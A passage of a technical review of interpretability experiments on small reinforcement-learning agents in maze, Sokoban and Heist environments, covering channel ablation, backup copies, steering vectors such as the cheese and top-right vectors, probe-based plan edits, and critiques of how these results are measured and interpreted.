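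Removing the memory of 37 path channels hurt the agent's performance about four times as much as removing that of 37 other channels. This comparison is the most useful because the groups are the same size, and removing more channels would probably do more damage whatever they contained. The result is strong evidence that the agent relies on its stored route.

The 37 other channels may still matter, because they include the ones that pass the next action to the final layers. The network recomputes the next action at each move, so losing the older contents of these channels has little effect. Removing the channels completely would presumably cripple the agent.

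The agent still solved about a third of the levels without a stored route in the path channels. On those levels, it could apparently work out enough of a route at each move or use information stored elsewhere. The stored route is therefore necessary for many levels but not all, and the drop in levels solved would probably differ on an easier or harder set of levels.

A lower solve rate also doesn't show what kind of information the agent has lost. Removing a channel that represents walls would also stop the maze mouse from reaching the cheese, even though that channel isn't a goal feature. The path channels represent both where the boxes should go and how to get them there, and an agent that lost either would fail the level. To tell which it had lost, one would have to look at how it failed. If it still pushed boxes competently but onto the wrong squares, that would suggest a problem with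 the goal rather than a loss of skill.

Some of the drop may also reflect a lack of time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level. A probe showed that its planned route improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before starting, about 75% of the early circles disappeared, so the agent seems to use them to gain time to plan. Without its stored state, it can't build on the planning it did during earlier moves.

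The replacement value also affects such scores, because zeros or averages can push a network into unnatural states, and activations from another input may add misleading information.

### How a backup copy hides a goal

If removing a feature changes nothing, the agent may still have been using it. Suppose two channels in the maze network both mark the cheese, and the later layers follow whichever signal is stronger. Removing one channel has no effect because the later layers then follow the other, but removing both makes the mouse ignore the cheese. A researcher who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

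This may also be why Arghal and colleagues could change their language model's move only by replacing the activations of all its layers at once.

The Sokoban results show little sign of such copies among the path channels. Removing the memory of 37 randomly selected path channels out of 59 (63%) caused 72% of the drop that removing the memory of all 59 did. If these channels stored spare copies of one another's contents, removing some of them should have had little effect until the last copies were gone. This inference assumes that the random selection was typical, and there could still be copies outside the path channels.

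Backup copies are more likely in the maze network, since the 11 channels are probably not the only ones that track the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced these 11, any others could still respond to the real cheese, so the 40% figure probably understates how much the mouse's choice depends on where the cheese is.

One could measure this by taking the replacements from the same maze with only the cheese moved. The walls and the mouse's position would then be the same, which removes the main problem with swaps between different mazes. Replacing all 128 channels in this way has exactly the same effect as moving the real cheese, because the network has no memory and all its later computation depends on this layer. The researcher would then replace only the 11 cheese channels, and after that only the other 117. Here are two invented results, given as the share of decision squares where the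 top action changes:

| Channels replaced | No backup copies | Backup copies |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 60% | 20% |
| Other 117 channels | 0% | 20% |
| All 128 channels | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, the 11 channels account for the whole effect of moving the cheese. In the second, replacing either group has a fairly small effect because the other still marks the original location. The two effects add up to 40%, so at a third of the squares where the action changes, it changes only if both groups mark the new location. Testing the 11 channels alone would not show this dependence on both groups.

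An agent can also recover from an edit without backup copies, because it observes its surroundings at every step and can work out the missing information again. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the Sokoban agent and then stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. An edit made for only one move may therefore have no lasting effect, even if the agent relies on its stored route at every move.

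## Steering the maze agent to a new target

Resampling copies information from a real maze into the network, while in steering the researcher makes the information up. If the cheese channels determine where the mouse goes, writing a new location into them should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues tried this by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

### Changing one activation

The edit uses channel 55, one of the 11 cheese channels:

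1. Choose a target square in the maze.
2. Find the matching position in the channel's 16×16 grid. A square four-fifths of the way across the image matches an activation four-fifths of the way across the grid.
3. Run the network on the image as usual, up to this layer.
4. Set the activation at that position to +5.5.
5. Let the network finish its computation, and draw the mouse's move from the resulting probabilities.
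6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after every move, with the same target.

The game has 25×25 squares, so each activation covers about two and a half of them. The edit therefore marks a small area rather than an exact square.

The mouse often walks to the marked area instead of the real cheese. But it doesn't go to some marked areas, much as it doesn't always go to real cheese. When Mini and colleagues applied the same edits to other mazes of the same size, the mouse's most probable path sometimes didn't change.

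Real cheese gives channel 55 an activation of about 0.6, so the edit is roughly nine times as strong as the natural signal. The team chose this value by testing different strengths on one maze. Such a strong signal may work through pathways that the network doesn't normally use. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes the same problem in the Heist agent, where most successful edits at a single location needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

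Setting the whole of channel 55 to zero made the mouse only slightly less likely to seek cheese. So a strong signal in this channel can redirect the mouse, but the mouse barely needs the channel, presumably because other channels carry the same information. The steering result alone would make channel 55 look much more important than it is.

Another version of the edit marks the target with a value of +1.0 in each of the 11 cheese channels. This is closer to the natural signal, at least in channel 55, and still changes only 11 activations.

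### Measuring whether the mouse gets there

To score these edits, Mini and colleagues use the normalised path probability. For a target *t* steps from the start, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the mouse makes the correct first move, *p*₂ the probability of the correct second move from the next square, and so on. The root keeps distant targets from scoring lower just because their paths are longer, so a mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.95 scores 0.95 at any distance.

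The score can make steering look more reliable than it is. At 0.95 per step, the mouse reaches a target 20 steps away without a pause or wrong turn only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), though it may still arrive later.

The score also doesn't show where the mouse goes wrong. Suppose one mouse makes each of 20 correct moves with probability 0.85. Another makes 19 of them with probability 0.99 each, but turns towards the target at the decision square with probability only 0.05. Both score about 0.85, and both reach the target directly about 4% of the time. But if the first mouse's errors are mostly pauses, it will usually reach the target eventually, while the second will nearly always go somewhere else.

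Finally, the score doesn't require the mouse to stop at the target. A square on the way to the top-right corner scores well even without an edit, because the mouse walks through it.

### Four conditions, two averages

Mini and colleagues calculated the score for every free square of each maze under four conditions. The averages are for 13×13 mazes:

| Condition | Cheese in the maze | Signal at the target | Average score |
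|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | No | None | Not given |
| One channel | No | +5.5 in channel 55 | 0.647 |
| Eleven channels | No | +1.0 in each cheese channel | 0.695 |
| Real cheese | At the target | The network's own response | Not given |

Editing all 11 channels therefore works slightly better than editing one. Both averages combine squares that are easy to reach with squares the mouse hardly ever visits, so neither is a good estimate of how often the mouse reaches any particular square.

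Calculating a completeness score for these edits requires two missing averages, one with no edit as the floor and one with real cheese as the ceiling. Mini and colleagues show both conditions only as coloured maps of the mazes. The maps show that the floor is below 0.647 and the ceiling is above 0.695, which allows a wide range of scores. The 11 channels would score 32% with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.90, but 89% with a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.72. The team released its code, so someone could calculate the real averages.

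Real cheese is a better ceiling than a perfect score of 1 because the mouse often ignores cheese. If the 11 channels carried everything the network uses to find cheese, a good imitation of their normal activity should attract the mouse about as well as real cheese does. An exaggerated signal might attract it more, so this ceiling is only approximate.

Real cheese attracted the mouse more than either edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but the crudeness of the edits could also explain the difference. Real cheese produces a patch of activity in each channel, probably at different strengths, while the edit sets a single activation in each channel to the same value. Copying the 11 channels' complete grids from the same maze with cheese at the target, as in the test for backup copies, would show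 which explanation is right.

### Targets far from the usual route

Steering works best near the route the mouse would take to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this in 100 mazes with an edit of +2.3 to the seven cheese channels they considered most effective. The average score was about 0.9 for squares on the route, below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it, and around 0.2 for squares 50 steps away. A mouse choosing randomly among its five actions would also score 0.2.

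Part of this decline is unrelated to the edit, since the unedited mouse also rarely visits remote squares. The team therefore divided each square's score with the edit by its score without it. This ratio peaked at about 5 fairly close to the route, then fell with distance. It stayed above 1 on average at every distance, so the edit helps even for remote squares, but it can't send the mouse to every square.

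Similarly, average scores are lower in larger mazes, yet Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in smaller ones. Both could be true, because every square in a small maze is close to the usual route, so scores are high even if the edit changes very little.

### The cheese vector

Instead of designing a signal by hand, one can calculate it from two runs of the network. Write *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) for the layer's activations in maze *m* with cheese at *c* and the mouse on the starting square *s*, and ∅ for no cheese. The cheese vector is

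*v* = *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) − *A*(*m*, ∅, *s*)

This is a list of 32,768 differences. As the mouse moves through the maze, the researchers add a multiple of this list to the activations at every step:

edited activations = *A*(*m*, *c*, *a*) + *αv*

Here *a* is the mouse's current square. The vector stays the same throughout, and *α* = −1 subtracts it.

Subtracting the vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese in most mazes. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of turning towards the corner rose substantially. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent.

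This result is guaranteed on the starting square, because subtracting *v* from *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) leaves exactly *A*(*m*, ∅, *s*), the activations for the maze without cheese. The method is tested only after the mouse has moved, because the researchers don't recalculate the vector for its new position.

The network's structure partly explains why the vector still works. Each activation in this layer depends on only part of the image, and cheese in the middle of the image can affect at most 100 of the 256 activations in a channel. If the mouse is far enough from the cheese, both at the start and later, its position doesn't change the activations that the cheese affects, so subtracting the vector removes the cheese's effect exactly. When the mouse is closer, the subtraction removes it only approximately.

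Mini and colleagues found that, in several mazes, applying the cheese vector made the mouse behave just as it did when they removed the real cheese, though in a few mazes it didn't. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent "cheese at this place" rather than a general desire for cheese.

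Turner repeated the experiment with Langosco and colleagues' other maze networks, and the cheese vector worked in nearly all of those that detour to reach cheese. The effect was less clean in the network trained with cheese in the top-right 14×14 squares. It was hard to judge in the 2×2 network because that network rarely seeks cheese.

### The top-right vector

Turner's top-right vector is based on an observation by Peli Grietzer, another member of the team. The mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when it can reach a square closer to the extreme corner. Let *m*′ be the same maze with an extra passage to such a square. The vector is

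*u* = *A*(*m*′, *c*, *s*) − *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*)

The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper subtracts the modified maze from the original, but the paper's appendix and Turner's description both subtract the original maze from the modified one. Adding a vector computed with the main-text formula would amount to removing the passage.

Adding *u* at each step made the mouse more likely to turn towards the top-right corner at decision squares. In one maze, the mouse normally stops at a dead end well below that corner, but with the vector added it reached the corner. The effect in that maze was small at half strength and strong at normal strength. At 20 times normal strength, the mouse mostly tried to go down or left.

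Turner also found that a top-right vector from one maze often works in another, but a vector from a 3×3 maze sent the mouse to the centre of a much larger maze. Turner describes this only as strange. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image with walls around them, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is near the centre of the image. The vector therefore probably marks a place in the image, much as the cheese vector does. If it had given the mouse a general goal of going to the top right, the mouse should have gone to the top-right corner of the larger maze.

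### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the cheese vector weakens cheese-seeking, but adding it has almost no effect. Adding the top-right vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it doesn't make this less likely. These results don't fit the idea that the mouse has a desire for cheese and a desire for the corner, and that each vector adjusts the strength of one of them. If that were so, adding a vector should strengthen the desire and subtracting it should weaken it. Turner reports not knowing why the vectors behave this way.

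Working out the edited activations on the starting square suggests an answer:

| Edit | Activations on the starting square | Maze that produces them | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | *A*(*m*, ∅, *s*) | The maze without cheese | Mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | 2*A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) − *A*(*m*, ∅, *s*) | Probably none | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | *A*(*m*′, *c*, *s*) | The maze with the extra passage | Seeks the corner more |
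| Subtract the top-right vector | 2*A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) − *A*(*m*′, *c*, *s*) | Probably none | Almost none |

The edits that work change what the maze appears to contain, by removing cheese or adding a passage. The two that don't work try to add cheese where there already is some and to remove a passage that isn't there. For the cheese vector, the team similarly suggested that a stronger signal may not matter if the network already detects the cheese.

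Two predictions follow from this explanation, and both would be easy to check. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty square. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that has the extra passage should make the mouse less drawn to the corner. Both results are certain on the starting square, so the test is whether they hold as the mouse moves.

The explanation is incomplete, though. Adding the top-right vector at five or ten times its normal strength also produces activations that probably match no real maze, yet the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly and was drawn to the corner. Adding the cheese vector may have had no effect partly because the median probability of turning towards the cheese was already 0.81, which left limited room for an increase. But half of the mazes started below that, so some increase should have been possible.

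The mouse may still have two goals, but these vectors don't measure or adjust the strength of either. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector, and obtained both effects at once. This suggests that the two edits don't interfere much with each other. However, it is weak evidence for separate goals, because both edits push the mouse towards the corner at the decision square.

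Other results complicate the idea of two separate goals. The mouse sometimes settles at a dead end that is neither the cheese nor the corner, so the second goal may not be "reach the top-right corner". The "go up" and "go right" channels near the end of the network can lead to either the cheese or the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that many components each favour a particular move, and that the last layers add up their influence. Under this hypothesis, the mouse goes to the cheese when the components favouring moves in that direction have the stronger combined influence. The network could then behave as if it were choosing between two goals without representing either goal's strength anywhere.

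### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The team's first write-up described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader questioned this description, because the channel might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, if someone wants their keys and you convince them that the keys are in the kitchen, they will go to the kitchen, but you haven't changed what they want.

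One team member replied that changing the agent's cheese-seeking motivation includes changing where it "thinks" the cheese is. By "motivation", the team meant the part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a place, normally the location of the cheese. Any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. Another member argued that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start slightly different computations, each of which makes the agent more likely to seek cheese under different conditions.

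The first reply's definition of "motivation" is reasonable, but it covers both the location of the cheese and whatever makes the mouse approach it. The reader's distinction matters for control. Editing a belief redirects this mouse because its response to cheese is simple. The reader expected such edits to be much less reliable in a smarter agent with complicated plans, and the team member agreed.

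If channel 55 encodes only the cheese's location, it can explain where the mouse goes when it seeks cheese, but it can't by itself explain why the mouse seeks cheese in one maze and goes to the corner in another.

The existing evidence favours the belief interpretation. The steered mouse tends to ignore marked places far from its usual route, and it also tends to ignore real cheese far from the corner. We would expect this if the edit makes the network respond as though cheese were at the marked place, and later layers determine whether the mouse goes to it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a desire to reach the marked place could also be weaker than the desire for the corner.

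The network's structure supports the same conclusion. Each activation in channel 55 depends on at most about two-fifths of the image. In a large maze, the activation at the cheese's location often can't reflect the mouse's whole path to the cheese, but the length of that path affects whether the mouse goes there. At least part of the choice must therefore happen later in the network.

A clearer test would need an agent that sometimes wants to avoid cheese. One could train a new mouse in light and dark mazes, rewarding it for reaching the cheese in light mazes and penalising it in dark ones. The researcher would then find a channel that affects where the mouse goes, remove the real cheese and mark an empty square in that channel:

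| What the channel encodes | Light maze | Dark maze |
|---|---|---|
| The location of the cheese | The mouse approaches the marked square | The mouse avoids it |
| The place the mouse is heading for | The mouse approaches the marked square | The mouse approaches it |

Cheese was never harmful in the original mazes, so the belief and desire interpretations both predict that the mouse will approach the marked square. The new experiment would distinguish them, but only for the new mouse. Training that mouse to avoid cheese in some mazes might give it separate representations of where the cheese is and where to go, even if the original mouse lacks them. There may be no definite answer to whether the original mouse's representation is a belief or a desire.

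Heist allows a similar test without a new reward. The agent usually collects the blue key before the green one, so the green key is often visible while the agent is heading elsewhere. A channel that encodes the green key's location should mark it from the start, whereas a channel that encodes the current target should mark the green key only after the agent collects the blue one.

A researcher would also need to check that such a channel isn't just responding to a particular place or route. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* has a method that keeps both constant. Its agent walked once through a T-shaped maze, and at each step the researchers recorded the activations for four versions of the same image, which differed only in whether a blue key, a green key, a red key or a gem was at the end of the path. But the maze contained just one object at a time, so this experiment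 alone can't distinguish the object that is present from the object the agent is pursuing. To do that, the researchers would have to put at least two keys in the maze and compare the activations before and after the agent switches from one to the other.

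## Steering plans and the choice among several goals

A cheese edit gives the mouse one place to walk to. In Sokoban, where an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, researchers have tried to change whole plans. Bush and colleagues did this by using their probes in reverse. A probe scores each answer *k*, such as "left" or "never", with a list of weights *w*ₖ. To write that answer into the plan at a square, the researchers add these weights to the square's activations *g*:

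new *g* = *g* + *w*ₖ

This raises the probe's score for answer *k* at that square. If the network reads its plan in a similar way, the agent should act as if *k* were its plan.

### Making the agent take the long way

Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent can do the same thing by a short or a long route. In some, it can walk to the boxes by either route. In others, three boxes are next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

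At every step, the researchers add "never" to the squares of the short route. They also add the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it. The edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route, so disrupting the agent's behavior without redirecting it would count as a failure.

The 200 levels of each type were made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, the team added random directions of similar size. The table gives success rates averaged over five trained probes and five random ones, with the standard deviation between probes in brackets.

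| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

Edits to the agent's route nearly always worked. Edits to a box's route were much less reliable in the first layer than in the third. The probes had read box pushes best in the second layer, so the layer where a plan is easiest to read isn't necessarily the best place to change it.

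In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the plan on squares they hadn't edited. They marked only the first square of the long route, but after four steps the probe decoded a plan that continued further along that route. The agent seems to have worked out the rest of the route itself, which is better evidence of a changed plan than a single altered move would be.

### Random directions that sometimes work

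The random probes used as a control gave very different results, which the averages don't show. For the agent's route in layer 3, the average was 27.8% and the standard deviation 37.9 percentage points. Since success rates can't be negative, a spread this wide means that at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels, and the other four must have averaged less than 18%.

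A random direction can succeed because these levels offer only two routes, so anything that keeps the agent off the short one will tend to send it along the long one. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks, the success rate fell much further for edits to the agent's route than for edits to the boxes' routes. Edits to the agent's route therefore seem to work largely by keeping the agent off the short route, and a random disturbance on the same squares might sometimes do the same.

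The probe directions still did far better on average. But five random probes are too few to show whether one random direction in five or one in 50 would work as well as a trained probe. A hundred would have been a better control. The small spread between the trained probes doesn't settle this, because five probes fitted to the same data probably find nearly the same direction. The most convincing result is for box routes in layer 3, where random directions hardly ever worked.

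The success rate also depends on the strength of the edit. When Bush and colleagues multiplied the added weights by a small number, the edit had too little effect, and when they used a large one, the success rate fell again. Marking more squares of the long route helped weak edits but harmed strong ones. The team attributes the harm to strong edits pushing the activations outside their usual range.

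### Helping the agent solve a level

Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They designed 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent made this mistake every time, but it solved most of the levels if it had to stand still for a few steps first.

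The researchers then marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would later step onto, or marked the first box to be pushed out of the way. Either edit could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. In the second layer, marking the agent's path worked very well, while marking the push did no better than a random direction. In the third layer, marking the push worked much better than marking the path. The researchers suspect that the network detects conflicts between its plans in or just after the second layer, which would explain why a planned step into the corridor stops the agent from blocking it.

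These edits give the agent part of a good plan, which it uses to pursue the goal it already had. In the shortcut levels, the agent takes a longer route but still gets the boxes onto the targets, so there too the edits change how it reaches its goal without changing the goal.

### Changing one move at a time

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels they had labelled in their own Sokoban network. In 10,000 situations, they changed the activations so that the agent should make a different move from the one it was about to make. They compared the results with edits from an earlier study, in which Taufeeque and colleagues had used probe directions in the same network:

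| What the edit changes | Channels edited directly | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the grid | 99.7% | |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% | |
| Box paths | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | | 13.2% |

The scoring in the earlier study was generous, because the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They adopted this rule because the agent often would not push a box where it would get stuck, which they considered reasonable behaviour. When each attempt was scored separately, the box probe succeeded in only 49.3% of cases, the agent probe in 7.1% and the next-target probe in 4.6%.

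Three tries would raise these scores even if the agent had no tendency to avoid getting stuck. If each try succeeded independently, 49.3% would become 87%, 7.1% would become 20% and 4.6% would become 13%. The published best-of-three scores are 82.5%, 20.7% and 13.2%. Most of the increase is therefore what we would expect from more attempts, so it doesn't by itself confirm the team's explanation.

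For box paths, editing the channels directly was only slightly better than using a probe, and the two studies may have used levels of different difficulty. For agent paths, direct editing was much better, but it still worked only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the agent-path channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they didn't exclude cases where it was pushing one.

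### Why the best controls explain the least

Taufeeque and colleagues traced a chain of channels through the network. The agent-path channels copy the boxes' routes, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push, and add the agent's walk to the box. The next-action channels, which come last in the chain, pick out the agent's immediate move and pass it to the final layers.

Editing the end of this chain works 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising. Changing the action probabilities directly would always work, but it would reveal nothing about the agent's goal. A signal for "left" looks the same whether the agent is fetching a box, pushing it towards a target or walking around a wall. The feature for which target the agent will fill next would reveal the most about its goal, but editing that feature gave the least control.

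Box paths are an exception to the pattern, since they are further from the output than agent paths but control the agent better. A ranking of features by steering success would still put the next-action channels at the top, so a researcher who used it to identify goal features would choose the ones that carry the least information about goals.

The network may still contain information about the next target despite the poor result. The probe for the next target was fairly inaccurate, with an F1 score of 0.54 against 0.86 for box directions, so the direction the probe learned may have been the wrong one to edit. The network may also not need to store a box's target separately, since the target is wherever the box's route ends. Bush and colleagues describe cases where the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then changes the route of one.

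An explanation in terms of goals should predict what the agent does after the first move. If an edit really changes a box's destination from target A to target B, it should make the agent push the box left when B is to the left and up when B is above. If a wall then blocks the route, the agent should find another way to B. An edit that only produces the move "left" would leave the agent pushing against the wall or returning to target A. In several of Bush and colleagues' examples, a new wall blocked the unedited agent's planned route, and the agent planned a different one for the same box.

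Explaining the agent's choice also requires knowing why it prefers one plan to another. Taufeeque and colleagues partly explained this preference for routes. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The agent's preference for short routes seems to arise in a similar way. The network extends routes by a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first. The path channels do not appear to encode route length.

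Some edits help the agent get more boxes onto targets by improving its skill, without changing its goal or its choice of route. A 1.4-fold increase in the strength of the connections that extend routes let the agent solve a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. Its routes no longer faded out over long distances.

### Four objects and a fixed order

Heist is better suited to testing whether an edit can change an agent's destination, because the agent can head for several objects. It collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The Heist results in earlier sections come from a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock.

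Its author trained a smaller version of the mouse's network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels. The agent learned to finish almost every level. Most experiments used one saved copy of this network, and copies saved at other points in training differ in some details of individual channels.

In ordinary levels, locks force the agent to collect the keys in a set order. A cross-shaped test maze had no locks and one object in each arm, so the agent could have walked straight to the gem. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Like the language model that picked up useless keys, it kept collecting an object it no longer needed.

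The network doesn't appear to have a separate channel for each object. In the T-shaped maze described earlier, a channel's average activity rose and fell in nearly the same way over the walk, whichever of the four objects was at the end of the path. The correlations were 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in layer conv4a. The main difference between objects was the level of activity.

These correlations are less informative than they seem, because the walls and the agent's positions were identical in all four versions. If a channel responded mostly to those, its activations would rise and fall together across the versions whatever the object was. The difference in activation level is more interesting, but a channel that reacts more strongly to some colours than to others would also produce it.

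### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activity tells the network which object to pursue, raising or lowering it should change the agent's choice. The author added the same number to every activation in a layer and tried many different numbers. These were among the best results in the cross-shaped maze:

| Layer | Added to every activation | Object the agent went for |
|---|---|---|
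| conv1a | Not given | Gem, 50% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv4a | 0 (no edit) | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |

Adding 4.8 in conv4a changed the agent's 93% preference for the blue key to a 94% preference for the green one. The agent still found its way through the maze, although it more often collected nothing when the added number was very large or very small. Other methods, including vectors like those Mini and colleagues used on the mouse, worked much less well in this agent.

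The edit controlled more than the next move, since the agent walked to a different object and picked it up. Whether the edit changed the agent's preference among *objects* depends on how they were arranged. Their positions within the arms varied from trial to trial, but swapping them between arms would matter more. If the green key were always in the same arm, an edit that made the agent favour that arm would produce the same 94%.

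The author also acknowledges that it is hard to know beforehand which number will lead to which object. Trying many numbers and reporting the best makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Choosing the number in one set of mazes and measuring success in another would remove this bias. The correction would probably make little difference to an effect as large as 94%, but it might make a difference to the 12.2%.

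### Places still to visit

The author proposes that negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit. At the start of a level, large parts of some channels are strongly negative, following the shape of the maze. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to nearly zero. The average activation of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one level.

Adding a positive number would then make the level look further advanced than it is, so the agent would behave as though it already had the blue key and go for the green one. This explains the most striking result well, but it doesn't explain the other results in conv4a. Increasing the number further should make the agent go for the red key and then for the gem, but red-key choices peaked at a negative number and gem choices never exceeded 3%. The author doesn't know why lowering the activations leads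 to the red key. The results in conv2a fit the idea better, since the gem needed a slightly larger number than the red key.

Setting activations to zero gives more direct evidence. In the cross-shaped maze, the author did this for three of the four arms. The paths were still open, but the agent went to the unedited arm in every test. When the author moved the objects to different arms, the agent still avoided the edited areas. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to steer the agent every time, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

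The author sometimes describes the negative activations as suppressing later targets. The experiment contradicts this, because removing the suppression should have made the agent more likely to go to those targets. The result fits the author's other description, in which negative values mark places worth visiting.

But setting every activation in an arm to zero may simply hide the object there, much as deleting it from the image would. The agent would then walk to the only object it could still detect. This would show that the network needs these activations to find objects, which is also true of ordinary object detectors, but not how the agent chooses between objects it can see. A more informative edit would leave the image unchanged and set the activations around the blue key to the values they normally have just after the agent collects it. If the agent then went to the green key and then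 the red one, the activations would be working like a list of remaining goals.

### From target to direction

To find out where the network works out its target and its next direction, the author trained probes on each layer:

| What the probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
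| Direction of movement | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The last three layers are fully connected, so their activations no longer correspond to places in the image. The author concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. The decline in target accuracy after conv3a supports this. Direction accuracy fits the conclusion less well, since it is already almost as high at conv3a as at fc2.

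The high scores for the current target have a simpler explanation than a representation of the agent's goal. Because the order of the keys is fixed, the target is nearly always the first object in that order still in the maze, so a probe can predict it from which objects are left. The cross-shaped maze would help distinguish these explanations. In the 7% of runs where the agent didn't go for the blue key first, a probe for its goal should predict the object it was heading for, while a probe for which objects are left should still predict "blue".

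The same probes could test the steering result. If adding 4.8 in conv4a changes the agent's target, the output of a probe on fc1 should change from "blue" to "green" in the runs where the agent goes to the green key. If the output stayed "blue", the edit would probably be changing the agent's direction without changing its target.

The scores for fc3 are puzzling. The author suggests that the information disappears as the network compresses it into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. But action probabilities contain the direction of movement almost by definition. Either the probe failed on this layer, or the layer doesn't feed the agent's choice of action in the way the explanation assumes.

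The author also checked whether the shared channels were mixtures of several features, using five sparse autoencoders for each of the layers conv3a and conv4a. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its layer had channels, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly. The agent performed at 102% of its normal level with the rebuilt activations of conv3a and at 99.6% with those of conv4a. But like the original channels, the new features responded to several objects at different levels, and editing a single feature could send the agent to more than one kind of object.

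This is evidence against a hidden set of separate "blue key" and "green key" features, but its strength depends on how many of the autoencoder's features were active at once. Near-perfect reconstruction is easiest when many features are active, and in that case the autoencoder could rebuild the activations without separating the objects.

### When an edit is stronger than anything natural

The author also set a single position in one channel to a chosen value, in a maze with all four objects. Different values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects, which suggests that the level of activity specifies the target. But most of the values that worked were far outside the channel's normal range. The author warns that such edits exploit the structure of the network's weights without imitating how the network normally works, and considers the experiments with zeros stronger evidence.

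A strong edit can make a feature look more important than it is, even if the edit works through a pathway the network always uses. Suppose the agent goes to whichever object has the highest score, and the blue key leads the green key by 5 points. A channel adds half its activation to the green key's score. In normal play its activation is between 0 and 2, so it adds at most 1 point and never changes the choice. If a researcher sets the activation to 20, the channel adds 10 points, and the agent goes to the green key every time.

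Other features may do nothing in normal play. Suppose a later layer ignores a channel until its activation passes 10, which never happens in normal play. Setting the activation to 20 then gives the channel an influence it doesn't otherwise have. The edit in the example above at least gets the direction of the channel's influence right, but this one shows only how the network would respond to an input it never receives.

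The number added to a whole layer is harder to judge. Adding 4.8 is a modest change compared with the rise from −12.6 to −0.8 in channel 18, but it applies to every channel at every position, including channels that normally stay constant. Each activation could be within its normal range while the combination never occurs in a real level. Setting a whole area to zero has the same problem, even though zero is a common value. The author accepts that the network may not be choosing its target through the same pathway when it responds to the added number.

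Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with a weak edit and increasing it gradually. If the agent changes its target while the activations still look like those from real levels, the feature probably affects its ordinary choices. If the target changes only once the edit is several times stronger than any natural signal, the success rate measures how much control the researcher can gain and is weak evidence of the feature's normal influence.

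### An agent that could not be steered this way

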